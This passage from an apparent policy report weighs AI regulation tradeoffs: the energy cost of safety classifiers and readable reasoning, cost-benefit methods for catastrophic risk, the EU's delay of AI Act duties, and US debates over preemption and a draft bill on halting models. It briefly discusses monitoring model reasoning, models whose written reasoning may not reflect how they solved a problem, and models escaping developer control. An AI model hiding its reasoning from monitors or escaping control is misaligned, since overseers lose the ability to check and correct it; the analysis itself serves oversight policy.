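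Running models on users' devices weakens central oversight more, because the developer can neither see what users do nor ban them, as with published weights. This is good for privacy. Apple and Google control the software on most phones, so they can build in a filter that ordinary users will not remove. The filter would not stop someone who runs an open model on a laptop.

How much this matters depends on what small models can do. The most dangerous abilities appear first in large models but later reach models below the size thresholds in the frontier AI laws. The best protection for models that run on devices is therefore to keep dangerous knowledge out of the training data, as in the *Deep Ignorance* experiment, because that does not require anyone to monitor the models later.

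### Energy rules that reach AI

Since August 2025 the AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to document a model's known or estimated energy consumption and give this information to regulators on request. Most open models are exempt. Developers who use the form in the EU's voluntary code of practice report the energy used in training but, for everyday use, only a benchmark of the computing required. The Act sets no limit on either, so it does not penalize developers for the extra energy a safety classifier uses. Regulators also won't learn from the form how much energy is used for monitoring.

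Other EU rules cover the buildings, requiring data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment to report their energy and water use every year. They must also report *power usage effectiveness*, the site's total electricity divided by the electricity its computers use. A site that uses 100 megawatt-hours for computing and 20 for cooling and other needs scores 1.2, the maximum that Germany's 2023 efficiency law set for sites opening from July 2026. The electricity a safety classifier uses counts as computing, so running one does not worsen the score, and these rules barely conflict with oversight. Running a wasteful model does not worsen the score either, so the rules do little to make AI itself more efficient.

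Proposals that charge for computing would create a real conflict. Bornstein and Bedi want a cap-and-trade system, in which companies receive allowances, buy more if they need them, and sell any they don't use. In the most common existing version, a company's free allowance depends on its output and on a benchmark, such as 90 percent of the average. Suppose an average developer needs 100 units of computing to produce its answers. It would receive allowances for 90 units and buy 10 more. If only this developer added the 2025 classifiers, it would need 124 units and have to buy allowances for 34. With probes instead, it would have to buy 11. A regulator could exempt safety computing, but developers would then have a reason to label ordinary computing as safety work.

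Bornstein and Bedi also review proposed taxes. One would charge data centres 5.2 cents per kilowatt-hour. A million chatbot requests at 0.34 watt-hours each would then cost $18 in tax, and the 2025 classifiers would add about $4. Another is a *token tax* on the pieces of text that companies sell to users. If it covered written reasoning, it would favour models that reason silently, even if they used just as much electricity. Early fuel economy standards had a similar flaw because they rewarded makers for selling smaller cars. An electricity tax treats written and silent reasoning alike, so it is better for anyone who cares about both AI safety and saving energy.

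Some governments restrict data centres. Singapore paused new ones from 2019 to 2022, and many developers built across the border in Johor, Malaysia. People there protested in February against how much water AI facilities use, according to Eco-Business' *AI's energy appetite is outpacing deployment of AI-based climate solutions*.

Some people support such limits because they are worried about AI itself. In December 2025 the American senator Bernie Sanders called for a moratorium on new data centres, partly to give democracy time to catch up with the technology. A moratorium is a crude safety measure, because a planning board cannot easily tell a site that will be used to train frontier models from one that will be used to analyse hospital scans. A local ban may also just move the building elsewhere, as Singapore's experience suggests.

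A shortage of computing could weaken oversight, because every check would displace paying work. A developer with a fixed number of chips would have to turn away about 19 percent of its requests to run the 2025 classifiers, compared with about 1 percent to run probes.

### Which conflict is larger?

Visible reasoning creates a larger conflict than classifiers do, with more at stake for both energy and safety. Suppose written reasoning takes two-thirds of the energy spent answering requests, and developers could halve the reasoning without making the answers worse. On the earlier assumptions, a rule that kept the longer text would forgo savings of 25 TWh in 2025 and 75 TWh in 2030, more than thirty times the energy that low-compute classifiers add. The two-thirds and the half are guesses, but the forgone savings would still be much larger than the classifiers' energy use if both fractions were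 considerably smaller.

The difference in safety matters more. A regulator can require checks on every request that add only about 1 percent to computing, at least for the dangers that Anthropic's classifiers cover. AISI finds that other methods cannot yet fully replace readable reasoning, and nobody has a substitute for it that adds so little computing.

Even so, requiring models to write longer reasoning would be a poor use of 25 TWh. A model that can solve a problem without written reasoning may write text that has little to do with how it solved it. Requiring companies to publish how much their models can do without written reasoning would be more useful, and draganover urges all frontier companies to publish this. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) proposes a fuller set of indicators, one for each of five conditions that monitoring depends on, so that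 readers can see which condition failed first. Measuring them would take some extra testing, which uses less energy than any other part of oversight.

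## How can the risks be compared when nobody knows the probabilities?

Regulators can roughly estimate how much an oversight requirement adds to electricity use, wages or delays, but they have no comparable estimate of its benefit when it is meant to prevent a disaster that has never happened.

Risk-risk tradeoff analysis needs a probability for each harm. For infants on aircraft, Newman and colleagues could look up how many passengers died per 100 million boardings, but no comparable figure exists for the risk that an AI system helps somebody spread a disease.

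### What makes AI harder than aircraft

Experts disagree widely about how likely AI is to cause human extinction. In a 2022 tournament held by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median estimate of the chance that this would happen by 2100 was 3 percent among AI specialists and 0.38 percent among *superforecasters*, people with a record of accurate predictions. The two groups exchanged arguments for months, but their estimates hardly moved closer together.

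A record without disasters is weak evidence that the risk is low. If the chance of a catastrophe were 26 percent a year, ten years without one would still happen about one time in twenty. Ten such years therefore rule out only yearly risks above 26 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence. Ruling out a risk of 1 percent a year would take about 300 years without a catastrophe, and the early years would be evidence about models that nobody uses any more.

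The possible losses are also too large to measure with the usual dollar value per death. If 100 million people died and each death counted as $13 million, the loss would be $1,300 trillion, more than ten times what the world produces in a year. Livermore (2022), in *Catastrophic Risk Review*, adds that counting only the people now alive would understate the harm of extinction, because extinction also prevents all future lives.

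The side effects of a safety rule are much easier to measure than the harm it prevents. A company can count the days its customers waited for a model, but nobody can count the attacks that a month of testing prevented, so the rule can look worse than it is. An advocate can just as easily make the opposite mistake by multiplying an enormous loss by an invented probability, which can outweigh any side effect.

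Livermore thinks the bigger problem in the United States is procedural. The White House office that reviews regulations, which Graham once ran, examines the costs and benefits of rules that agencies propose, but it does not normally examine an agency's decision to propose nothing. Livermore thinks government inaction is far more likely than government action to worsen catastrophic risks, so this is a serious gap. Under Graham, the office sometimes wrote to agencies urging them to act, and Livermore wants a regular review of catastrophic risks built on that practice.

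### Break-even analysis

Regulators can use *break-even analysis* to calculate how large an uncertain benefit must be for a rule to justify its costs, as in the calculation of how few deaths EPA's turbine rule had to prevent. They need to know the rule's cost and the size of the harm, but not the harm's probability. The Department of Homeland Security has used this method for rules against terrorism, where it also lacks probabilities.

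As an illustration, suppose that an AI rule costs $10 billion and targets an event that would kill one million people. If each death counts as $13 million, the event would cost $13 trillion. The rule pays for itself if

Cut in probability = cost of the rule ÷ cost of the event = $10 billion ÷ $13 trillion ≈ 0.08 percentage points

If the rule also delays useful systems and users lose $50 billion as a result, the total cost is $60 billion, and the rule has to cut the probability by about 0.46 percentage points to be worthwhile. If the delay caused deaths instead of financial losses, the regulator could compare deaths directly. Apart from other costs, a delay that kills 1,000 patients is worthwhile if it cuts the chance of a million deaths by more than 0.1 percentage points.

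Few people have an intuitive sense of how large 0.08 percentage points is, so it helps to ask what share of the risk the rule must remove. That share depends on how likely the event would be without the rule.

| Chance of the event without the rule | Share the rule must remove if it costs $10 billion | Share if it costs $60 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.8% | 4.6% |
| 1% | 8% | 46% |
| 0.1% | 77% | Impossible |

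Someone who puts the danger at 10 percent should accept almost any rule that does some good. Someone who puts it at 0.1 percent should reject the costlier version even if it works perfectly. In the middle row, the argument is about the $50 billion. That dispute is more useful because economists can study the size of the loss from delay.

Break-even analysis can't show whether a rule will remove 8 percent of the danger. Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026), in *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, find some categories of measure more promising than others, but a ranking doesn't show how much any of them would reduce the probability. Break-even analysis also assumes that the rule lowers the probability, but a rule that drove development to a more careless company might raise it.

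The size of the harm is easier to estimate than its probability. American insurers already have to estimate what hypothetical terrorist attacks would cost them, and *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, 2026) proposes the same exercise for the most severe AI risks. Because insurers would have to pay the claims, their estimate would be more credible than a round figure such as a million deaths. But it would mostly cover insured losses and would be little help in judging how likely the event is.

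RAND has applied break-even reasoning to AI twice. In an October 2025 report, its researchers explored what must be true for prevention, mitigation and response measures to justify their costs. In March 2026, it published a break-even analysis of a major national investment in research on AI trustworthiness, safety and security. Society Speaks' *인공지능 신뢰성, 안전성 및 보안에 대한 주요 국가 R&D 투자 현실 검증* (2026), a Korean-language discussion page about the study, describes the analysis as a test of whether such an investment could pay off across a range of plausible assumptions about AI's risks, benefits and costs.

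If such a research programme cost $10 billion, like the rule in the illustration, it would break even by cutting the chance of the million-death event by 0.08 percentage points. It could also break even by preventing a more ordinary disaster. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed Windows computers around the world and cost about $13 billion, according to estimates that Jackson cites in his RAND paper on the AI race. A 77 percent chance of preventing one AI failure of that size would justify the programme's cost, even if the calculation left out catastrophes. Research also delays nobody's access to a model, so the $50 billion would not apply, and the programme would be much easier to justify than a rule that costs the same.

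### What a one percent risk is worth

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Charles Jones (2025) estimates how much society should pay for safety. American policymakers value a life at roughly $10 million. At that value, a person would pay $100,000, more than a year's output per person, to avoid a 1 percent risk of death. Spread over twenty years, that comes to about 5 percent of national output a year.

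That figure applies only if the money removes the whole risk. If it removed a tenth, the same arithmetic would justify about 0.5 percent a year. Jones then builds a model that varies the effectiveness of the spending and other assumptions. He reports that in most of the cases he considers, spending at least 1 percent of output each year is worthwhile, even if future generations are given no weight. For the United States, 1 percent is roughly $300 billion a year. Stanford GSB (2026), the business school where he teaches, quotes him as saying that a 1 percent probability justifies economically large measures.

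Jones compares spending on AI risk with the response to Covid-19, when the United States gave up about 4 percent of a year's output to deal with a mortality risk of about 0.3 percent. He uses this to show that large spending on AI risk would not be unusual, but it also casts some doubt on his higher figure. At the same rate, a 1 percent risk would justify giving up about 13 percent of one year's output in total, or less than 0.7 percent a year over twenty years, which is about an eighth of what the $10 million value implies.

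The difference may mean that the country spent too little on Covid-19, or that people will not pay to reduce large risks at the rate they pay to reduce small ones. Economists estimate the value of a statistical life mostly from small risks, such as those workers accept in dangerous jobs for extra wages. A worker who wants $1,000 more to accept a one in 10,000 risk of death may not have $100,000 to avoid a risk of one in 100.

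Even the lower figure is large, and it supports Jones's main point that spending to prevent a catastrophe can make sense when the catastrophe is unlikely. The figure doesn't show that any particular measure works. By Jones's reasoning, a rule that cost 1 percent of output and left the danger unchanged would still be a waste.

### When precaution forbids the cure

Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar who headed the White House regulatory office under President Obama, argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the strong form of the precautionary principle gives regulators no guidance. The principle requires them to act against any possible danger until somebody proves there is none, even if nobody can calculate the benefit of acting. But regulation also creates possible dangers, so the principle forbids it too.

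Under this strong principle, a regulator would have to block a model that might help design a virus. She would also have to allow it, because the same model might help design the vaccine and nobody can prove that people would be safe without one. Sunstein thinks the principle seems to provide guidance only because people notice some dangers and overlook others. A regulator who thinks mostly of misuse finds it obvious that precaution means blocking the model, while a doctor may find it just as obvious that precaution means allowing it.

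Defenders of precaution reply that hardly any government uses the strong version. In its 2000 communication on the principle, the European Commission asked for proportionate, provisional measures and an examination of the benefits and costs of both acting and not acting. This is a fair reply to Sunstein, though a principle with these conditions comes close to the weighing it was supposed to replace.

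Sunstein proposed a narrower rule, the *Anti-Catastrophe Principle*. It applies only when some outcomes would be catastrophic and nobody can assign probabilities to them. The regulator then chooses the option whose worst result is least bad, an approach called *maximin*. Sunstein adds that regulators must still consider what the precaution costs and whether it creates a catastrophic risk of its own.

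The economist John Harsanyi objected to maximin in 1975. Under maximin, he argued, a person choosing between a bad job in New York and a good one in Chicago would have to refuse the good one if it meant flying, because the plane might crash. Sunstein's conditions answer part of this objection, since there are statistics on plane crashes. But they leave open how far-fetched a catastrophe must be before a regulator can ignore it.

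The principle works well for some AI rules. Suppose a law requires developers to protect the weights of a model that can help make biological weapons. The worst result with the law is wasted spending on security, and the worst result without it is a pandemic, so maximin favours the law. The principle works badly for a long halt to frontier AI. Those who favour a halt fear that AI could kill everyone, while Bostrom's model of launch dates starts from the deaths that superintelligence might prevent. Since a catastrophe is possible with or without a halt, the regulator again needs probabilities to choose.

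### Why the worst case can dominate

In 2009, the economist Martin Weitzman raised a deeper difficulty in his work on climate change. He started from how quickly disasters become less likely as they get larger. The probability falls very fast in a *thin-tailed* distribution and slowly in a *fat-tailed* one. In the invented figures below, each disaster is ten times as large as the one before. It is also 100 times less likely in the thin-tailed columns and five times less likely in the fat-tailed columns.

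| Deaths | Chance (thin tail) | Expected deaths | Chance (fat tail) | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10% | 100 | 10% | 100 |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 10 | 2% | 200 |
| 100,000 | 0.001% | 1 | 0.4% | 400 |
| 1 million | 0.00001% | 0.1 | 0.08% | 800 |
| 10 million | 0.0000001% | 0.01 | 0.016% | 1,600 |

If the distribution of disaster sizes has a thin tail, an analyst can ignore the larger disasters because small ones account for nearly all of the expected deaths. But when the tail is fat, each larger disaster adds more to the expected deaths than the one before, so the total depends on where the analyst stops counting.

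Weitzman proved a stronger result, which he called the *dismal theorem*. People who learn about a danger from limited data are left with a fat tail, because they can't rule out that the danger varies more than they have seen. If they also place no limit on how bad losing everything would be, they should pay an unlimited amount to avoid the danger, so cost-benefit analysis gives no usable answer.

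William Nordhaus, another climate economist, replied that the theorem holds only if the tail is fat enough and the dread of total loss is strong enough, and that people do not in fact pay unlimited sums to avoid remote chances of ruin. Robert Pindyck pointed out that the answer is no longer infinite once the analyst sets any limit on how bad a loss can be. He also found that even a thin tail can justify strict policies if the likely losses are large. Moreover, pandemics, nuclear war and AI may all have fat tails, and society cannot spend everything on each of them.

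The critics are right that the theorem can't set a budget. It is still a useful warning against relying on a single estimate, since a regulator who prepares only for the most likely AI accident may leave out most of the expected harm. The choice of ceiling will largely determine the result, so the analyst should at least publish it.

### Choices that hold up in several futures

Another approach is to look for a policy that does acceptably well whichever probability is right. Researchers at RAND developed this approach, called *robust decision making*, for long-term planning. In the following invented example, a government chooses among three policies without knowing whether AI will be dangerous. The figures are total losses in billions of dollars.

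| Policy | AI turns out safe | AI turns out dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | 0 | 1,000 |
| Tests and monitoring | 20 | 600 |
| Long ban | 500 | 400 |

Maximin favours the ban because its worst possible loss is 500, compared with 600 and 1,000 for the other options. But tests and monitoring have the lowest expected loss at any probability of danger between about 5 and 71 percent. An official who puts the probability at 10 percent and one who puts it at 60 percent can therefore agree on the policy.

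The agreement does not extend to an official who puts the probability at 2 percent, because she would still choose no rule. Cutting the cost of the tests from $20 billion to $5 billion would help more than arguing with her, since the tests would then be the best choice from about 1.2 percent upwards. The result also depends on the three policies and two futures the analyst chose. A moderate policy easily looks robust when the alternatives are extreme, so a fair analysis should include several moderate ones.

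In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) uses an economic model of an AI company that divides its computing power among safety research, research on more capable models, and customers. A regulator wants more safety research but limits how much service customers may lose. Gan tested a rule that takes the extra computing for safety research from customers and uses it early. In the model, if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 75 percent, the rule cuts it to 51 percent, and if the chance is 25 percent, the rule cuts it to 14 percent.

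In both cases the result is within one percentage point of what he got with the best rule he tested that also slows capabilities research. A regulator who accepted the model would not need to know which starting figure was right, but she would have to trust its assumptions about how much safety research achieves, which are probably as uncertain as the danger.

Jackson makes a similar argument for resilience, meaning measures that limit the damage from accidents of any kind. Better defences against AI-designed diseases would also help against natural ones. A company that limits how many orders an AI agent may place in an hour is safer whether the agent is faulty or a criminal controls it. These measures also work before anyone knows who or what caused an incident. They are well suited to cases where the probabilities are unknown, but they are the weakest protection against a catastrophe too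 large to recover from.

### Is it worth waiting for better evidence?

A regulator who doesn't know enough can wait and learn. Economists use the term *value of information* for how much knowing more is expected to improve a decision, and they compare it with the cost of getting the information. The previous example shows how this works if we assume the probability of danger is 10 percent.

With no further information, tests and monitoring are the best choice, with an expected loss of $78 billion. Suppose that a one-year study would reveal for certain whether AI is dangerous, and that a dangerous AI has a one-in-five chance of causing its disaster during that year. If the government imposes no rule during the study and then picks the best policy, the expected loss is $52 billion, so waiting is better than choosing a permanent policy today.

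But the government can introduce the tests now and study the question at the same time. If a year of testing costs a fifth of the full $20 billion, the expected loss falls to about $48 billion. Starting with a cheap rule is better than waiting here, mainly because it reduces the damage from an early disaster. This result depends on being able to drop the rule later. It would also change if the tests were expensive, or if the danger was very unlikely to appear within the year.

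Studies rarely settle such questions. A study that is unlikely to change what the government does is worth little, however interesting its results. Some choices, such as publishing a model's weights, can't be undone, which is a reason to wait for evidence before making them. But if a patient dies while officials wait, that loss is irreversible too.

Some information about the risks is inexpensive to collect. Romanosky and colleagues suggest well-structured disclosure programmes and legal protection for researchers who look for flaws in AI systems. The incident reports that California and New York require also provide information. Reports of near misses are especially valuable for catastrophic risks because they provide data before a catastrophe happens.

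### The American rulebook

American agencies follow a White House document, *Circular A-4*, when making such calculations. Its 2003 version, issued under Graham's name, recommends a break-even calculation when an agency can't quantify an important benefit. For rules with yearly effects above $1 billion, it also calls for a formal analysis of uncertainty with probabilities, which may come from a structured survey of experts. An AI rule with effects that large would need such an analysis, even though the 2022 tournament showed how much experts disagree.

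The Biden administration revised the circular in November 2023. Among other changes, it lowered the main *discount rate*, the yearly percentage by which later effects lose value, from 3 and 7 percent to 2 percent. An executive order of 31 January 2025 told officials to withdraw the revision and restore the 2003 text.

The change in discount rate matters most for distant harms. A loss of $1 billion in fifty years is valued at $372 million today at 2 percent, but only $34 million at 7 percent. For a loss ten years away, the figures are $820 million and $508 million. Livermore says discounting is one reason agencies undervalue protection against catastrophes. For an AI disaster that might happen within ten years, however, the choice between these rates changes the present value of the loss by less than a factor of two, while the experts' probabilities differ by a factor of eight.

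Requiring a cost-benefit analysis probably wouldn't by itself stop a frontier AI rule. Agencies withdraw about 6 percent of rules during White House review, and the reviewing office sends back fewer than 1 percent. In court, about 30 percent of challenged rules have failed, but mostly for reasons other than their economics. Judges usually accept a debatable assumption if the agency gives a reason for it, and they have accepted rules meant to prevent financial crises even when nobody had quantified the rules' benefits.

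One exception came in 2011, when the federal appeals court in Washington struck down a rule on electing company directors because the Securities and Exchange Commission had analysed its economic effects badly. Congress had told the agency to consider efficiency and competition, so the wording of a future AI law would matter too.

The 2025 order may be a bigger obstacle. It requires agencies to identify ten rules for repeal whenever they propose a new one, and to offset the new rule's costs with savings elsewhere. A $10 billion AI rule would have to meet both requirements no matter how many deaths it prevented. The order exempts national security rules, which gives officials a reason to describe AI safety as a national security issue.

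### Matching the method to the harm

Routine AI harms, such as wrongly refused loans, missed tumours or collisions with driverless taxis, happen often enough for regulators to count them. Regulators can therefore use ordinary cost-benefit analysis, with ranges where the figures are uncertain, and can run trials when they need better data. The Swedish mammography trial cost far less than a wrong decision for a whole country would have. Precaution is a poor guide for these harms, because it means ignoring evidence that regulators have.

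Large accidents short of catastrophe, such as one on the scale of the CrowdStrike outage, are rare but have precedents in other fields. Insurers' estimates and break-even analysis are the best ways to assess them.

For catastrophic risks, no single method is good enough. Break-even analysis shows how much a rule must achieve to justify its cost, and comparing several possible futures shows whether the choice depends on the disputed probability. If it doesn't, the regulator can act without settling the dispute. Otherwise, she should look first for a cheaper version of the rule and for information that could change the decision.

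| Method | What the regulator has to know | Where it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cost-benefit analysis | Probabilities and prices for all important effects | Routine harms |
| Break-even analysis | The cost of the rule and the size of the harm | Rare accidents, and catastrophes with a range of probabilities |
| Anti-Catastrophe Principle | The worst result of each option | Cheap precautions against irreversible harm |
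| Robust choice | A fair set of futures and policies | Disputes over how likely a catastrophe is |
| Value of information | What a study could reveal and what waiting costs | Routine harms, and catastrophic ones if a cheap rule applies meanwhile |

The Anti-Catastrophe Principle is appropriate only when the precaution has minor drawbacks and creates no catastrophic risk of its own. Securing dangerous model weights meets both conditions, but a ban on training frontier models meets neither, so both supporters and opponents of a ban need an argument about probabilities.

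## Who should decide, and when should the decision be revisited?

Break-even analysis and the other methods help only if the official using them wants to see both sides of a tradeoff, and many officials have good reasons to look at only one.

### Harms that nobody has to count

Legislators usually give an agency one main task and judge it by that task. An AI safety regulator, like a drug regulator, will get more blame for allowing something harmful than for holding back something useful. If it holds back a model that would have given hospitals a better diagnostic tool, any resulting deaths will appear in the statistics of a health ministry that had no part in the decision. Even careful staff at the regulator could miss those deaths, because counting them isn't part of their job.

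Dividing the work among several agencies doesn't solve the problem, because each can do its own job well while nobody assesses the combined effect of their decisions. In the EU, for example, the Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models, national authorities protect personal data, and competition officials look for cartels.

The people harmed by a side effect also differ in how well they can make themselves heard. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026) cites the economist George Stigler's argument that companies with a lot at stake influence rules more than the scattered public does. A developer that loses $1 billion to a delay will hire lobbyists. If the same delay costs 100 million users $10 each, the total loss is also $1 billion, but few of them will write to a legislator. Regulators are therefore least likely to overlook companies'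 own costs, and more likely to overlook patients waiting for a tool or users whom a company wrongly reports to the police.

### The offices that check other regulators

Since 1981, US federal agencies have had to send their major rules, with an analysis of costs and benefits, to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), the White House office that Graham and Sunstein once ran. OIRA normally has up to 90 days to review a rule before the agency proposes it, and again before the agency issues the final version. It seldom sends a rule back, but it passes drafts to other agencies, and Sunstein has described collecting their comments as a large part of its work. Health officials could use this stage to object to a Commerce Department rule on AI testing.

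OIRA also meets with outsiders, and these meetings show the imbalance that Stigler described. The Center for Progressive Reform, which favours stronger regulation, examined 1,080 meetings held between 2001 and 2011 and found that about 65 percent of participants represented regulated industries, roughly five times as many as represented public interest groups. OIRA has sometimes pushed for more protection, though. In 2001 Graham urged the FDA to finish a rule requiring food companies to list trans fats on labels, and the agency issued it in 2003.

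Before proposing a major law, the European Commission writes an *impact assessment* that compares the economic, social and environmental effects of several options. Since 2015 a Regulatory Scrutiny Board of Commission officials and outside experts has judged the draft assessment before the Commission adopts the proposal. The board rejected about four in ten first drafts in 2016 and 2017. In December 2020 it rejected the first assessment for the AI Act, and in March 2021 it accepted a revised one with reservations.

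Much of what governments do about frontier AI is outside both offices' remit. OIRA reviews agencies' rules, but not bills in Congress or orders to a single company, such as the 2026 order that made Anthropic take down a model. The European board does not review changes that the Parliament and national governments make to a proposal. They added the duties on general-purpose models during the negotiations, so the Commission's 2021 assessment did not cover those duties.

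### How the EU reweighed its AI Act

The Commission proposed to amend the AI Act on 19 November 2025, as part of a package of changes to digital law called the Digital Omnibus. One reason was competitiveness. Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, had warned in 2024 that complicated digital rules were holding European companies back. The other reason was that the technical standards explaining how to comply were late. The Commission's guidelines on which systems count as high-risk were late too, and were still drafts when the final text appeared in July 2026, according to the law firm Paul Weiss.

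SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reports that the Parliament and the national governments failed to agree in April and reached a deal in May. The governments gave their final approval on 29 June, and the text appeared in the EU's official journal on 24 July, according to Garrigues' *The AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published*. Publication came nine days before the duties on uses such as hiring and credit would have started.

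| Rule | Original date | Date after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses such as hiring and credit | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in products such as lifts and toys | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content, for systems already on sale | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| New bans, including intimate images made without consent | None | 2 December 2026 |
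| General-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |

The reform also gave the AI Office a larger role in enforcement, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). DLA Piper stresses that the Act's basic structure remains in place and that a separate proposal on data and privacy law is still pending.

Late standards are the better reason for a delay. A company that follows an official standard can presume it meets the matching duty. Without one, it has to guess what the law requires, and it may have to redo the work when the standard appears. Waiting for the standards therefore saves money that would have done little for safety. Competitiveness is a weaker reason because it has no natural end and would apply just as well in December 2027.

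The Commission's original proposal tied the date to the standards. The duties on uses such as hiring would have started six months after the Commission confirmed that companies had the support they needed, and in December 2027 at the latest. The legislators chose a fixed date instead. Companies can plan for it, but the duties will start even if the standards aren't ready.

The Commission did not carry out a full impact assessment, so the Scrutiny Board gave no opinion. Officials published a working paper estimating the savings and argued that the changes were targeted. In the same month the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, criticised the Commission for taking similar shortcuts on other urgent proposals, including a reform of corporate sustainability reporting.

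An assessment could have estimated what people would lose during the sixteen-month delay. As a hypothetical example, if lenders used high-risk systems on a million applications a year and the duties would cut wrongful refusals from 3 percent of applications to 2 percent, the delay would lead to about 13,300 more wrongful refusals. The Commission might still have chosen the delay, but its critics could have disputed the estimate.

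Some of the loss is permanent because the Act exempts high-risk systems already on the market when the duties start until their makers change the design significantly, though systems used by public authorities must comply by a later deadline. A hiring tool sold in 2027 may therefore be exempt for years, which gives companies a reason to launch before December.

In November 2025, well before the final vote, 127 organisations, including unions and digital rights groups, signed a letter against the package. The EU's data protection authorities asked legislators to consider keeping the original date for some duties, such as transparency. Legislators cut two months from the Commission's proposed grace period for marking AI-generated content and tightened the proposal's text on sensitive data, but they did not shorten the main delay.

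### Should Congress override state laws?

In the United States, the argument is over whether the federal government or the states should decide. A federal law can override state laws on the same subject, which is called *preemption*. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

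In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft AI bill that would override state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called it the best federal framework for frontier AI so far but thought its sweeping override would make it do more harm than good. The frontier part became a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, in July.

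A single national law would spare companies from following fifty different state laws. For frontier developers this benefit is small now, because California's and New York's laws are so similar. The stronger argument for overriding state laws is that states may soon pass stricter ones that differ more from each other.

The main danger is that Congress could override state laws before the federal ones work. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) examines a federal framework that OpenAI proposed. The override could take effect at once, but the tests and trained auditors that would replace state law don't exist yet. Khan cites cybersecurity as a warning, since officials there still had no settled definition of a reportable incident four years after Congress passed a reporting law in 2022. At that pace, a three-year override would end before its replacement was ready. Congress could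 avoid the gap by letting the override start only when the federal tests are in use.

An override would also prevent regulators from comparing the results of different state rules, such as a 72-hour deadline for incident reports in one state and a 15-day deadline in another.

### Who has to prove what?

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes its terms. The Commerce Department could stop a model only by persuading a federal court that the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escaped its developer's control. No other agency could suspend a model.

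The two size limits are roughly consistent. At NHTSA's value of $14.1 million per death, 50 deaths amount to about $700 million. The demand for proof matters much more because it determines in advance how to treat every uncertain case.

Suppose a model might enable a cyberattack that would cost $100 billion. Holding the model back for a month would give the developer time to fix the flaw but cost users $1 billion. An official who simply compared the expected losses would hold the model back whenever the chance of an attack was above 1 percent.

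A burden of proof replaces that 1 percent with another number. The table compares the 1 percent figure with two hypothetical rules. One requires the government to prove that an attack is more likely than not, and the other requires the developer to prove that the chance of an attack is below 0.01 percent.

| Chance of an attack | Expected damage | Comparing the losses | Government must prove the danger | Developer must prove safety |
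|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $0.1 billion | Release | Release | Block |
| 2% | $2 billion | Block | Release | Block |
| 60% | $60 billion | Block | Block | Block |

In the middle row, the government loses in court although blocking would be worth twice its cost. The "more likely than not" rule would give the right answer only if a month's delay cost users $50 billion. Putting the burden of proof on the developer leads to the opposite mistake in the top row, where blocking goes ahead although it costs more than it is worth. Under either rule, nobody has to compare the losses in a particular case, because whoever chose the burden of proof has already done so.

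Anthropic's draft gives no percentage, and a judge might accept a much lower chance as "imminent". But Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, points to two further obstacles. The court would decide every question without deferring to the department or the independent evaluators. It would also have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode notes that the draft does not tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model in use. A judge would hear about that harm anyway, since the government has to prove it. Still, the draft lists only the harm of blocking the model, the same fault that Rascoff and Revesz found in the regulatory bills of the 1990s.

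*Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a statement in which Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, defends the approach. Cimino compared it to emergency powers over workplace safety and chemicals. He called the power to halt a model substantial and wanted to guard it against abuse, but agreed that the bar for using it must not be so high that nobody ever does. The fear of abuse is reasonable after the government's erratic treatment of Anthropic's models in 2026. Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, replies that workplace accidents are ordinary dangers, while a mistake with a frontier model may be impossible to undo. He wants the government to take a model down first and argue about it afterwards.

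Under American workplace law, a judge can order an employer to stop an imminently dangerous practice before hearing the employer's side, but that first order lasts at most five days. An AI law could likewise require little proof to start a block and more to continue it. In the example above, five days would cost users about $170 million, so a short block would be worthwhile if the chance of an attack were at least 0.17 percent. Officials would need better evidence to extend the block for another month.

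The draft would also make the decision hard to revisit, because only Congress could tighten the rules. It would override state laws on incident reports and outside evaluation, and Hashim writes that it would give the Commerce Department no power to set standards for evaluators or for safe models. In June, Anthropic had asked for more, including mandatory testing and a government power to block or delay dangerous models, according to Quartz (2026). It also urged Congress not to override state laws without a rigorous federal law, according to Miami Herald's *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws*. Cimino has promised to rewrite the part on state laws. EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* reports that Amodei said on 7 December that he had not read the text and that his staff had gone beyond their task.

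Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January. According to the Lawfare article *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (2026), this could bring a federal standard, but not an end to the patchwork of state laws.

### Ways to build in a second look

Regulators of a new technology face what Carvão and colleagues describe as the *Collingridge dilemma*. Early on, they can easily change the technology's course but don't know its effects. By the time they know the effects, people depend on the technology and its course is hard to change. Legislators can reduce the problem by deciding at the start how they will reconsider a rule. Procedures for doing this differ most in what happens if nobody reconsiders the rule.

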